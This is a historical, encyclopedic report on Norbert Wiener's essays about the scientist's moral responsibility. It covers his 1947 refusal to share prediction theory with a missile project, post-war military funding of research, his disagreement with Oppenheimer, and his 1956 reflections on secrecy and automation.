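# Norbert Wiener's essays on the scientist's responsibility in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

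## Wiener's refusal in "A Scientist Rebels", 1946–1947

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964) was an American mathematician who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 and founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In January 1947 he published an open letter, "A Scientist Rebels", in the *Atlantic Monthly*. In it he refused to send one of his wartime papers to a man working on guided missiles, and said he did not expect to publish anything more that the military could misuse. He returned to the subject over the next nine years in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (the Bulletin), a Chicago magazine founded in 1945 by scientists from the atomic bomb project. These essays discuss a scientist's responsibility for what other people do with his results, and Wiener's view of it changed between the first and the last.

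### War work and the atomic scientists

Wiener had worked willingly for the military during the Second World War. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services (Najafi and Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 2003). He worked on anti-aircraft fire. A shell takes seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner must aim where the aircraft will be, while the pilot swerves to make that position hard to guess.

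Wiener treated the aircraft's path as a partly random signal. His prediction theory takes the observed, noisy track y up to the present moment t and forms a weighted sum of its past values:

predicted position at time t + a = ∫₀^∞ k(s) y(t − s) ds

Here a is the time the shell spends in the air, and k(s) is the weight that the gunner's computer gives to the position s seconds ago. Wiener showed how to choose the weights that minimize the average squared error, using only the statistics of such tracks. The mathematics is not specific to aircraft or guns, so the same method can remove noise from a radio signal or help steer a missile.

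Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to turn the theory into hardware. Reviewing a biography of Wiener in the New York Review of Books, the physicist Freeman Dyson wrote that the Army could not wait for it and took a simpler design from Bell Laboratories, so the Wiener predictor was never used in combat. The theory went into a report for the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which organised American weapons research. A reference in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) lists it as Report 370, dated 1 February 1942. This is probably the paper that the missile scientist wanted, though Wiener does not give its title in the letter.

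Wiener did not work on the atomic bomb. The chemist Harold Urey once consulted him about separating uranium isotopes, but Wiener recalled in a 1956 memoir that he showed little enthusiasm and heard no more about it. The scientists working on the bomb in Chicago had spare time by the summer of 1945, and in June a committee under the physicist James Franck wrote down their worries about its use. After the war, groups of scientists at several sites formed a federation. Smith (1965), in *A peril and a hope*, her history of the movement, lists the points they pressed on the public: the United States could not keep a monopoly of the bomb, there was no effective defence against it, and an arms race would probably end in the destruction of civilisation. They wanted international control. Robert R. Wilson, a physicist from the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, wrote in *Co-operation or Chaos?* in 1946 that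 he and his colleagues had not worked for four years to hand their country "a great club".

The movement's journal was the Bulletin, which the Atomic Scientists of Chicago published monthly. One issue in 1948 carried Oppenheimer's *Physics in the Contemporary World* next to an essay by the physicist P. W. Bridgman on scientists and social responsibility. Triclot observes in *Norbert Wiener's politics and the history of cybernetics* that Wiener shared the federation's core positions but played no special part in it. The federation was trying to change what governments did with an existing weapon, whereas Wiener started from a request he received in the post and tried to work out how one scientist should respond.

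### The argument of the letter

The sources disagree about who sent the request. The earliest evidence is the *Atlantic* editor's note introducing the letter, which describes the man as a research scientist at "a great aircraft corporation". Triclot identifies the company as Boeing, which is consistent with the note. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes Wiener refusing an Air Force request in 1946. This is harder to reconcile with the letter, because Wiener tells his correspondent to apply to the government for the paper, and so evidently thinks he works outside it. Perhaps the company was working under an Air Force contract.

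Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, opens by conceding that the paper is government property and that the man is free to ask the government for it. He then turns to the custom among scholars of giving information to anyone who seriously wants it. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he writes, to give information is "not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, sharing may still be harmless, but the giver can no longer assume so, and the free exchange of ideas must have some limits once the scientist has become an "arbiter of life and death".

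G. H. Hardy, who had taught Wiener at Cambridge, wrote in 1940 that real mathematics had no effect on war and left mathematicians with a clear conscience. Steve Heims reports in his introduction to the 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that Wiener thought this "pure escapism" and pointed out that electrical engineers used number theory, one of Hardy's examples of a useless subject.

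If there must be limits, Wiener did not want the military to set them. During the war, military agencies had restricted talk between scientists on related projects, and sometimes between scientists on the same one. This practice, called compartmentalisation, divides secret research so that each person knows only a small part of the whole. Wiener predicted that in peacetime it would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist" and eventually to the death of science. He does not explain how, but presumably someone who knows only one component of a device cannot judge what the device is for, and so cannot take responsibility for it.

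Wiener objects to the government's secrecy while he prepares to practise his own. He admits that he is censoring his own ideas and that this may sound arbitrary, but replies, "I will not accept a censorship in which I do not participate." As a general principle this is weaker than it sounds, since the missile scientist has no part in Wiener's censorship either. It is easier to defend as the narrower claim that a scientist who will bear some of the blame for a weapon should have a say in whether his own work contributes to it. The end of the letter supports this reading, because Wiener says he is sending copies to other scientists so that they can decide for themselves if they face the same situation.

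Wiener gives several reasons for refusing in this case. He writes that the scientists who built the atomic bomb found that such work gives unlimited power to the people they were least inclined to trust with it. He also thinks that spreading information about a weapon makes its use practically certain. This claim is too strong, and his own memoir contradicts it, since he wrote there that international morality and policy had kept the Germans from using poison gas against cities.

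The remaining reason concerns the controlled missile, his term for a weapon steered after launch. He argues that it can only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, that it gives no protection to civilians at home, and that possessing it encourages the insolence of "the military mind". The German V-2 rockets that fell on London fit this description well enough. But a steered missile can also chase a bomber, and Wiener had devised prediction theory to help bring down bombers. He does not consider a defensive missile. His argument about civilians would not have led him to refuse help with one, though his distrust of the military might have.

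Wiener's refusal is modest. He will not supply the paper or any information about it, but he does not disown his war work or ask the government to restrict access to the report. He grants that the man can get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, so he can protest only "pro forma", and he is glad the paper is scarce chiefly because this gives him the chance to raise the moral issue.

At the end of the letter, Wiener goes further and says he does "not expect to publish" any future work that may do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". Triclot writes that he swears to this, though the wording is closer to a statement of intent. Wiener could still control only his unpublished work, so this is the one sentence in the letter that could keep information from anyone. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires him to foresee what other people will do with mathematics.

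It is uncertain whether the Bulletin reprinted the letter. The posthumous *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* lists it only under the *Atlantic*. However, the bibliography omits an August 1947 article that Triclot cites from the Bulletin, so the lack of a Bulletin entry for the letter is weak evidence that it was not reprinted there.

### California and Harvard

Wiener had shown his reply to a colleague with a flair for journalism, who suggested sending it to the *Atlantic*. Wiener later wrote that he might have hesitated if he had seen how deeply he was committing himself, while the colleague committed himself to nothing. The consequences came soon, though this report relies only on Wiener's own account of them in his 1956 memoir.

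A former MIT teacher who had moved back to California proposed Wiener, without asking him, as head of or adviser to a new project on mechanical computation. The project came under the Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, but Wiener expected the armed services to take over its facilities for years. The post would also have meant secrecy, a police examination of his opinions and administrative duties. He thought of the *Atlantic* letter and felt he had to decline. He adds that he would probably have declined anyway because he did not see himself as an administrator, so the episode is poor evidence of what he gave up because of the letter.

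The offer also led Wiener to withdraw from a conference on high-speed computing machines, sponsored jointly by Harvard University and the Navy, where he had promised to give a paper. Having turned down one military connection, he felt he could not keep another. About two weeks before the meeting, he explained this to the organiser, Howard Aiken, a builder of early computers, and asked to withdraw. He came away believing there was time to take his name off the list of speakers, but Aiken only crossed it out on the printed programmes, which went to the participants and the press. Reporters asked Wiener whether the deletion was connected to his letter, and he said it was. When they went on to question Aiken, he assumed Wiener had plotted to discredit him and turn the conference into a scandal.

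Wiener was less strict at Princeton, where he spoke to mathematicians on prediction theory at a meeting for the university's bicentennial. In the same period, he refused to give one man a paper on the subject. He knew that the material could serve military purposes, but he counted on the abstractness of his talk and the inertia of his colleagues to keep it from immediate use. He seems to have distinguished between helping a declared weapons project and adding to general knowledge, though he does not say so in the letter.

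The memoir is an unreliable guide to the order of these events. Wiener starts the story in the autumn of 1944 and recounts the request, the letter, California and Harvard before he reaches the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Yet he cites Hiroshima in the letter, which the *Atlantic* printed seventeen months after the bombing. He also gives a motive in the memoir that is missing from the letter. He had begun to worry about the automatic factory, a plant run by computing machines with few production workers, and wondered whether he should keep his newer ideas to himself. The paper in dispute, however, was an old one. Ten years later he seems to have combined two separate worries, so the letter is better evidence of his reasons in 1946.

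### Fenwick's objections

James Fenwick, a columnist for the American Trotskyist weekly *Labor Action*, discussed the letter over two issues in the spring of 1947. In the first part of *Pure Science*, Fenwick (1947) called it the credo of "an honest and courageous man". In the second part, a week later, he thoroughly criticized its argument.

He asked how anyone could oppose the killing of civilians by missiles yet condone the same carnage through area bombing, the destruction of whole districts from the air. Wiener does not condone it. He declines to take part in "the bombing or poisoning of defenceless peoples", which covers the fire raids too. But he dates the end of scientific innocence to Hiroshima, which came after the fire raids. His best answer is in the memoir, where he concedes that an atomic attack differs little in dead and wounded from a heavy bombardment of the older kind. The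 difference he saw was political. Earlier wars needed the prolonged will of millions of people, whereas a few thousand could now threaten millions with destruction at little immediate risk to themselves. This is a good reason to fear the new weapons more, though it does not excuse the use of the old ones.

Fenwick also asked why it was moral to kill a soldier, who is often only a civilian in uniform, and immoral to kill his neighbour. Wiener has no developed reply, but his word "defenceless" suggests that he cared whether the victims could fight back, which is a different test from whether they wear a uniform.

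The historical record supports Fenwick's view of the military's guilt. Scientists had brought nuclear fission to the attention of the army and navy and pushed the bomb programme through despite official reluctance. Albert Einstein, a former pacifist, was among those who began the campaign. Wiener could accept all of this. In the letter he complains that scientists hand over power they cannot afterwards control, and his chief example is the story of the bomb. He also thought his colleagues were partly to blame. In 1948, in a passage quoted in Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener*, he wrote that a blend of "wheedling, bribery, and intimidation" would induce a young scientist to work on guided missiles or the atomic bomb. According to Heims, Einstein came to regard Wiener's attitude towards the military as exemplary.

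Fenwick's question about suppression is a stronger objection. He argued that nobody can tell at the time which results will become militarily useful, so a scientist who suppresses some of them has no principled place to stop. Wiener's own career supports this argument. He published the mathematics of irregular curves in the early 1920s as pure theory, and twenty years later he was using it to aim guns. Taken literally, a vow against publishing anything that "may do damage" would have covered that work too. Wiener could answer that a man who cannot foresee every use is still responsible for the ones he can, and that the use is obvious when the letter comes from a missile project. This answer justifies the refusal but not the vow. Wiener himself later gave up on suppression for a different reason, which was that other people would soon find the same ideas.

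Fenwick complained more broadly that one man's refusal could not affect the system. Research had become collective, he wrote, and only big business and the government could still pay for it; Harvard, MIT and Columbia had together received more than $200 million in wartime research contracts. He called the protest of scientists like Wiener "a brave but utopian gesture" and put his hopes in socialism. Wiener had already conceded part of this when he described his protest as pro forma. Wiener's letter did not discuss who paid for research, a subject he took up in the Bulletin in August 1947.

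## Military money and scientific independence, 1947–1948

By the time Wiener addressed research funding, the armed services were already the main patrons of American physics. This arrangement began during the war, when the government placed many of its weapons projects with universities. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the parent body of the NDRC, signed more than 800 contracts with non-profit institutions, mostly universities, and spent more than $330 million on them, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). The universities used this money to enlarge their laboratories, and in 1945 they expected it to end.

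### How the services replaced the OSRD

Vannevar Bush, who ran the OSRD, proposed a civilian replacement in the summer of 1945. Under his plan, which Time's *Bigger Better U.S. Science* summarises, the federal government would spend about $122.5 million a year on basic research and the education of young scientists. Most of this would eventually go in grants to universities, medical schools and research institutes. Congress argued over a national science foundation until 1950, and in the meantime the armed services funded research instead.

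In September 1944 a committee with army and navy members recommended finding a way to keep the country's leading scientists interested in military research after the war. The Navy acted first. In *Investment in basic research*, Emanuel Piore, who headed the physical sciences division of the Office of Naval Research, dates the office's programme to the autumn of 1945, when scientists were returning to peacetime work and needed funds to do so. By 1946 the office had authority to "plan, foster, and encourage scientific research", and Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* quotes the official reasons, naval power and national security.

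Military research budgets after the war were large by pre-war standards. Around mid-1946, Time magazine reported Navy contracts worth $600,000 with MIT, Wiener's university, and $350,000 with the University of Chicago. Caltech, Texas and Cornell had smaller ones. The five contracts totaled $1.65 million, but the Navy expected to spend about $45 million on research in all. The Army planned to spend about $90 million, and the Manhattan District, which had built the bomb, had set aside another $40 million. Before the war, the research budgets of all American universities had totaled about $30 million a year. This comparison exaggerates the change, because the universities would not receive all of the military money and only a third of the Army's $90 million was for basic research.

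Philip Morrison, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, told a *New York Herald Tribune* forum in October 1946 that the services had supported half of the papers at a recent meeting of the American Physical Society, and that some schools got ninety per cent of their research support from the Navy. He did not accuse the Navy of dictating results. Its contracts covered all kinds of work, and *Time* likewise found the services paying for studies of meteors and plant cells. But he expected that if the research produced no fearful new weapons, the money would dwindle and the services would start asking for such weapons in the remaining contracts, so that science would have been "bought by war on the installment plan". He thought physicists would sign the contracts anyway, because they now needed reactors and accelerators that their universities could not afford.

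The money did not dwindle. Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, puts federal spending on research and development at about a billion dollars a year by the late 1940s. Most of it passed through the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb programme, and the Korean War raised spending permanently. David Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, cites the historian Paul Forman's figure that the military provided 96 per cent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 per cent in 1954. These shares presumably include the AEC. Morrison was therefore right about the dependence on military money but wrong to expect a collapse.

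### The Bulletin's discussion of August 1947

The Bulletin took up the subject in *Military support of American science, a danger?* (1947), credited to Louis Ridenour, a physicist from MIT's wartime radar laboratory, and Albert Einstein. By early 1948 the magazine relied partly on a grant from a civilian group, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein chaired.

Einstein's article "The Military Mentality", published the same year, was probably his contribution to this exchange. John Stachel (2007) quotes it at length in *Einstein on the Military Mentality, and Rotblat on the Culture of Violence*. Einstein writes that people with this mentality treat bombs, bases and raw materials as essential and human desires and thoughts as secondary, so that the individual becomes "human materiel". He thought the danger was growing because offensive weapons had become much more powerful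 than defensive ones, which would lead governments to think about preventive war. The resulting insecurity would make political witch-hunts and state control of teaching, research and the press appear inevitable, and a public that already thought in military terms would not resist them.

Einstein was worried about a way of thinking that spreads with military power, so generous contracts would not have met his objection. Some of his predictions were borne out. The witch-hunts came, and the phrase "human materiel" was close to official usage. Kaiser quotes the physicist Henry Smyth, an AEC commissioner, who in 1950 called scientific manpower a "war commodity" and wanted it "stockpiled" and "rationed". Military control of research is harder to find in the early Navy contracts.

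Wiener contributed a separate piece, which Triclot cites as "The Armed Service are not fit almoners for education and science" ("Service" is presumably a slip for "Services"). An almoner distributes charity on someone else's behalf. If Wiener chose the word with care, he did not object to public money for research, only to the military distributing it. Bush's civilian grants would have met that objection, but not the one Wiener made a year later about administrators in general.

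### "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years"

Late in 1948 Wiener returned to the Bulletin with "A Rebellious Scientist After Two Years", which fills two pages of his *Collected Works*. Its central complaint, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Morale Quotes*, is that the scientist is sinking from an independent worker and thinker to a "morally irresponsible stooge in a science-factory", and faster than Wiener had expected. He writes that making people who ought to think answer to people with administrative power is equally ruinous for the scientist's morale and for the quality of the country's scientific output.

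Wiener probably uses "morale" to mean more than good spirits, since he has just called the stooge morally irresponsible. If so, he is claiming both that the new system corrupts scientists' consciences and that it makes their science worse. These claims are separate, because a scientist might do excellent work on a missile without ever asking what it was for, and a scrupulous one might do poor work in a badly run laboratory. Wiener connects them through the administrator, who tells scientists what to work on and so takes away their chance to judge its purpose and whether the problem is worth solving.

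Wiener gives no cases in this passage to support either claim. He had predicted in the 1947 letter that compartmentalisation would make scientists irresponsible, and he now reports that the decline is under way. He comes closest to explaining it in his remark of the same year about the bribery and intimidation of young scientists. Edward Speyer disputes part of this in Dissent's *Arms and the Man*. He writes that nobody bribes scientists to work on weapons, but that their laboratories have come to depend on defence funds and military agencies subsidise most jobs in science directly or indirectly. This seems the better explanation, given the figures for physics. It also makes the moral problem harder, because a scientist can turn down a bribe and keep his job, but he can't so easily turn down the money that pays for his whole laboratory.

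Wiener does not mention his refusal in the passage, so the passage is poor evidence of whether he renewed it, although the title suggests that he had not withdrawn it. The passage does show that his criticism had broadened. Sarah Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, groups him with the physicists of the bomb project, who mostly worried about their own contributions to weapons. This description fits the 1947 letter well but the 1948 passage less well, because there Wiener is complaining about how institutions organise research, which a scientist cannot change by declining a request.

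### Oppenheimer on the scientist's responsibility

J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had given the Bulletin's readers a more cheerful account of science a few months earlier. His lecture "Physics in the Contemporary World" dates from November 1947, according to his collection *The Open Mind* (1955), and the Bulletin printed it in March 1948. It contains his famous statement that "the physicists have known sin". He said physicists felt a special responsibility for the bomb because its physics had come straight from their laboratories and journals, and because they had suggested and supported the weapon.

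Oppenheimer did not conclude that scientists should refuse such work. He would not dispute that a scientist should take responsibility for the fruits of his research, but he thought such responsibility had always been ineffective and would remain so. It amounted to little more than an exhortation "to be properly uncomfortable". He reasoned that nobody can work out what a piece of research will eventually do for other people. A scientist can know only that sound work will produce knowledge. His true responsibility is therefore "to the integrity and vigor of his science", and he also has a duty, at least collectively, to communicate what he has found. Oppenheimer added that it would be tragically naive to expect this to ensure that people used science well.

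The argument from ignorance resembles Fenwick's objection to the 1947 letter, and neither applies to a request from a missile project. Oppenheimer also said that no scientist takes up or refrains from work because of its possible benefits and harms, but Wiener had publicly refrained from work because of its possible harms ten months earlier.

They disagreed about military money too. Oppenheimer noted that the AEC and the Office of Naval Research had heavily subsidised the new accelerators, and he welcomed this as technology repaying its debt to basic science. He said the eagerness of governments explained only a small part of the boom in physics. Much of the new knowledge continued research that physicists had been doing almost a decade earlier.

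Yet Oppenheimer's own standard gives more weight to Wiener's complaint about quality, because anyone responsible for the integrity and vigour of science has to object if its patrons are damaging them. The disagreement here is largely about the facts, and in 1948 Oppenheimer had the better evidence, since he could point to new particles and to progress in understanding electrons. But he did not discuss secrecy in the lecture, and secrecy conflicts with the duty to communicate and weakens his account of how physicists catch their mistakes. He said that in an open field the next issue of the journals takes care of error, but most of the people who could find an error in a secret report will never read it.

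### The Wabash talk and "The Megabuck Era"

Wiener made his fullest case about quality in a later talk at Wabash College in Indiana. According to Time, he left politics aside and argued that the scientist's new role endangered his "intellectual health". Until the Second World War, he said, American science centered on individual scholars who worked alone and shared their results voluntarily. Then radar and the bomb had to be built quickly, and every available young man joined the effort. Many of these men were not yet able to work independently, and much of the work was secret, so administrators divided it into small pieces. A scientist working on one piece did not know the larger problem, and his superiors often discouraged his curiosity about it. Commercial firms were already becoming more secretive, and military secrecy reinforced the habit.

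This explains the connection that Wiener had left unclear in 1947. Compartmentalisation harms research because a scientist who cannot see the whole problem cannot have ideas about it. Wiener added that secrecy often protects a scientist from inspection that would force him to use his money well. This is the weakness in Oppenheimer's account of error.

He also complained that the administrator, concerned with keeping "his machines, staff and ideas busy", had largely replaced the great original scientist as the ideal, and that people valued a scientist by how much money he spent. Kaiser gives two examples from the AEC that closely fit this description. In 1948 its scientific advisers said one large accelerator was enough for scientific purposes, but the AEC built two to protect physicists' morale. A July 1951 memo proposed that if N nuclear physicists wanted to use accelerators, and five made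 an effective team, the AEC should build N/5 accelerators. The number of machines would then depend on how many physicists had to be kept busy, whether or not there were enough good questions for them to investigate.

Other evidence counts against Wiener. Kevles concludes that physics flourished under defence patronage, including particle physics as well as fields of direct military importance such as microelectronics. Wiener himself had produced prediction theory for the NDRC, but he did so as an established mathematician with a broad view of the problem. His experience is therefore weak evidence of how a young man assigned one component would fare. His ideal of the lone scholar also suits mathematics much better than nuclear physics, where, as Morrison had pointed out, small groups could not afford the equipment.

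Wiener's claims about training were better founded. He told the Wabash audience that universities were beginning to produce physicists who did not know physics. They went straight to quantum theory, he said, without learning enough classical mechanics or optics, where many of the same problems appear in simpler form. He also said that the designers of translating machines were recruiting young people who knew almost nothing about language. These are a teacher's impressions, but Kaiser has found a related change in how American physicists taught quantum mechanics. In the mid-1950s, philosophical graduate courses averaged 13 students and gave about 13 per cent of their material to questions of interpretation, while more pragmatic ones averaged 39 students and gave less than 3 per cent. At Berkeley, a committee decided that a physicist working on the foundations of quantum field theory would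 not be particularly valuable because his subject did not readily supply thesis topics for the department's many doctoral students.

Kaiser attributes the change to crowded classrooms. He found no correlation between how a department taught the subject and where its graduates went to work, so it is unlikely that military employers were shaping the courses. He also criticises Forman's account of military patronage as "dollar determinism", because it does not explain how the money would alter anyone's ideas. Class size is part of that missing explanation, since the Cold War demand for scientific manpower helped to fill the classrooms. Wiener was therefore probably right that hurried mass training made physics narrower, though this did not require orders from the armed services.

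He returned to the subject in January 1958 with "Science: The Megabuck Era", in the *New Republic*. Triclot describes it as an attack on the "science factory", an image Wiener had also used in 1948, in which great administrators split up the work and keep the parts separate for military secrecy. It was a difficult time to make this argument, because the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, three months earlier, and the director of the American Institute of Physics saw "an almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion. In September 1958 Congress passed an education act worth about a billion dollars, which restricted aid to subjects Congress considered useful for defence.

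At Wabash, Wiener also gave a reason to think poor science and poor conscience go together. He said that quickly trained specialists have barely enough intellectual background for their supervised routine work, and "nothing left to spare for their duties as citizens". In 1947 he had blamed compartmentalisation for scientists' irresponsibility. By the time of the Wabash talk, he thought many of them could not judge the purpose of their work even if someone told them what it was.

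## Secrecy and the inventor's duty in "Moral Reflections of a Mathematician", 1956

In February 1956 Wiener returned to the Bulletin with "Moral Reflections of a Mathematician", which deals with the atomic bomb and his own conduct. The *Table of contents for issues of Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago* lists it on pages 53 to 57. The *Bibliography of Norbert Wiener* describes it as a reprint from *I Am a Mathematician*, his memoir of the same year, but does not identify the passages. They almost certainly come from chapter 14, "Moral Problems of a Scientist". That chapter covers the subject in 21 pages, probably too many to fit in five magazine pages, so some of its arguments may not have reached the Bulletin's readers.

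Those readers were still discussing atomic espionage. The January issue had carried two letters, one from Harold Urey, about a review of *The Atom Spy Hoax*.

### Why the secret could not last

After the war, some leading administrators of American science claimed that only Americans had the know-how to build an atomic bomb, and that no enemy could copy it for many years. Wiener knew several of these "popes and cardinals of applied science" and thought they underrated foreigners, especially those who were not of European descent. He had worked with scholars in many countries and had seen no sign that scientific ability was limited to white English speakers.

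The United States had also given away the most useful fact about the bomb, that it worked. A rival government no longer had to worry that years of nuclear research would fail. Wiener argues that the attack also gave every such government a motive, because its independence now seemed to depend on getting a similar weapon quickly. It would therefore push its own research and set up a spy network to obtain American secrets.

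Wiener accepts that the United States had to resist this espionage, but he points out that appeals to the loyalty of American citizens have no force abroad. If the two countries had changed places, he writes, Americans would have spied on the Russians and made a national hero of anyone who did for them what Klaus Fuchs or the Rosenbergs did for the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, passed bomb secrets to Soviet agents. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, an American couple, in 1953 for conspiracy to commit espionage.

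Wiener then compares the secret of the bomb to a military cipher. Soldiers assume that an enemy with enough reason and time can break any cipher. An army in the field therefore has ciphers meant to last an hour, a day, a week or perhaps a year, but expects none to last forever.

Suppose a secret stays valuable for a time V, and an opponent needs a time B to break it. Secrecy works if B > V. For an order to attack at dawn, V is a few hours, so a modest cipher is enough. For the design of an atomic bomb, V has no foreseeable end, so any finite B is too short. The value of the secret also shortens B, because an opponent will put more effort into breaking it.

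Wiener also thought that one or two of the scientists who knew the secret were likely to give it away, either out of conviction or under pressure. He concluded that secrecy is "at once very necessary and, in the long run, quite impossible", and that a country should not rely on it as its main protection.

This is a good argument against relying on secrecy permanently. It is weaker against using secrecy to gain time, since a cipher that lasts a year is still useful for that year. Wiener does not discuss what a government might do with the delay. The comparison also understates his case, because an enemy can learn the contents of a coded message only by breaking the code or stealing the text, while a foreign physicist can work out how to build a bomb without stealing anything.

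Wiener says that these ideas passed through his mind on "the very day of Hiroshima". That cannot be true of all of them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Fuchs confessed in 1950 and the Rosenbergs went on trial in 1951. It was clear by 1956 that the administrators had been wrong, so the chapter is poor evidence that Wiener foresaw their mistake. He may well have foreseen it, because the atomic scientists' federation was saying soon after the war that the American monopoly could not last. But he does not mention the point in the 1947 letter.

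*Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, is better evidence that Wiener disliked official secrecy before he wrote the memoir. In it he attacked the "blind and excessive classification" of military information and compared the mood of the country to that of Renaissance Venice, whose ambassadors gathered news with extraordinary precision while the state jealously guarded its own secrets. In the memoir he adds that wartime secrecy had sometimes hampered American scientists more than it hampered enemy intelligence. The scientists had put up with it because they expected it to end with the war. Instead, he writes, they became the custodians of secrets on which the life of the nation might depend, and the police went on examining their political opinions.

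### Wiener's criticisms of the bomb's use

After Hiroshima, Wiener was glad that the war had ended without the casualties of an invasion of Japan, but he had hoped the bomb would fail at the last minute. He thought Americans tended to treat a war like a football game with a final score, and that this made them overlook the new weapon they would have to live with afterwards.

His broadest worry was that a few thousand people could now threaten millions. He writes that war had moved from national effort to "private conspiracy", and he thought this especially dangerous because the Soviet government was as conspiratorial as the Nazis had been. This argument from the cost of killing holds for a bomb that already exists, which a few generals and airmen can deliver, but it holds less well for building one. Wiener himself calls the sums spent on nuclear research vast, though small compared with the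 whole military effort, and a government could not have spent them without the work of a great many people.

He also makes several charges about the decision to use the bomb. The best documented is that officials rejected a demonstration, which Wiener describes as a proposal to invite Japanese authorities to watch a test explosion in the South Pacific. In June 1945, the Franck committee did recommend a demonstration on uninhabited land, and the government did not hold one. But Wiener goes too far when he says that officials "utterly ignored" the qualms of the scientists who knew most about the bomb. A panel of scientists that included Oppenheimer considered the idea that same month and advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Wiener is right that the time between the first test and Hiroshima was short, only three weeks, but the discussion had begun before the test.

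Wiener presents his charge against the administrators as a suspicion. They had spent billions of dollars and would have to justify this to Congress. Their position would be strong if the bomb appeared to have ended the war, but a new administration eager to expose waste might have ruined them if they had kept it in reserve or merely demonstrated it. Wiener shows that these men had an interest in using the bomb, but he cites no document or conversation showing that this affected the decision. His only evidence that some of them shared the "gadgeteer's" desire to see the wheels go round is that he had met people of that type.

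Wiener predicted that many people in Asia would believe the United States had used on Japan a weapon it would not have used on white enemies, and that the Soviet Union would exploit this belief. This could happen even if the belief was false. Wiener "could not help wondering" whether it was partly true, but he also gives the main evidence against it, which is that the bomb was not ready until Germany was out of the war. He also worried about the loss of moral prestige. Scientists from many countries had worked together against the Nazis, and he doubted that the United States could assemble such a group again to defend its ordinary national policy.

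Wiener also expected scientists to suffer for the bomb. The public felt guilty and frightened, he writes, and would look for a scapegoat among people it regarded as magicians. He saw the anti-communist witch hunts of the following years as the result. His explanation does not fit the best-known case very well. In 1954 the government declared Oppenheimer a security risk. Heims traces this to a policy dispute, because Oppenheimer had urged delay on the hydrogen bomb while the dominant figures in the government wanted it as fast as possible.

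### From withholding to publicity

Wiener thought that his work on computing might change society as much as the atomic bomb. *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that gave the new science its name, explains how a fast computing machine could run an automatic factory. The machine would receive readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers instead of columns of figures, and would operate motors instead of printing results. Gauges would report what the motors had actually done so that the machine could correct them. He thought such factories needed only the kind of engineering effort that had gone into wartime radar.

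Wiener thought the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no labourer can live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the second to devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, but a person of average ability or less would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

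In the memoir, Wiener asks whether this gave him a right to personal secrecy like the one the government claimed. For some time he considered suppressing his ideas, but he decided this was impossible. The ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself", and if he kept silent they would reappear in the work of other people, who might say less about the dangers. He makes much the same argument about the bomb, that other people can find out for themselves what someone is trying to hide. He therefore decided to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" and to tell everyone what the new machines could do, for good and for harm.

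Wiener had good evidence that other people would find the same ideas. In *Cybernetics* he lists groups at Harvard, the University of Pennsylvania and the Aberdeen Proving Ground that were building computers during the war, with Princeton and MIT about to join them. The nervous-system researchers Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had applied mathematical logic to networks of nerve cells without knowing that the engineer Claude Shannon had applied it to electrical switches. Wiener's other premise, that his rivals would be less candid about the dangers, is a guess about their characters.

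When he changed his mind is harder to establish. The memoir suggests that he did so soon after Hiroshima, before the vow in the 1947 letter, but it is unreliable about dates. He had changed his mind by November 1947, when he signed the introduction to *Cybernetics*. He writes there that cyberneticians do not even have the choice of suppressing these developments: "They belong to the age". Suppression, he argues, would only leave the subject to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. So he held the view of the 1956 essay more than eight years earlier, and at most a year after the letter.

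By then Wiener was also helping to spread the mathematics of prediction. In the same introduction he reports that he has given part of a manuscript on the subject to the mathematician Joseph Doob, who is to turn it into a book, and that a former student, Y. W. Lee, is teaching the methods to engineers at MIT. He adds that the out-of-print government document on prediction is about to be reprinted. It came out in 1949 as *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series*. This was probably the paper that Wiener had refused to send the missile scientist. If so, the scientist could now buy it.

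### Unions and managers

Wiener took his warning to the trade unions first, because their members had the most to lose. By November 1947 he had spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a large union federation. They were sympathetic, but neither he nor they could get any further. He blamed the way unions chose their officials, who usually came straight from the workbench and knew a great deal about wages and disputes, but had never had the chance to study broader technical and economic questions. In his memoir, he describes two early contacts, an intellectual adviser with little authority and a high official of the typographers' union, and gives the same explanation.

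Wiener had more success with Walter Reuther, who led the United Automobile Workers. Reuther was willing to publicise Wiener's ideas in the union's journals, and according to Triclot the two men corresponded for several years. They considered setting up a permanent council of scientists and trade unionists to deal with technological change, but never did. Wiener also wrote about automation for ordinary newspapers, including the *St. Louis Dispatch*.

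Managers were more receptive than he had expected. In the winter of 1949 he spoke to the Society for the Advancement of Management, where an executive of the office-machine company Remington Rand supported him on both the technology and the social problems. Three years later he addressed a much larger audience at a symposium of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, where engineers from several industries confirmed what he said about the machines. Some were more optimistic than Wiener, but they spent much of their time discussing how to retrain factory workers as repair staff and what people would do with their new leisure.

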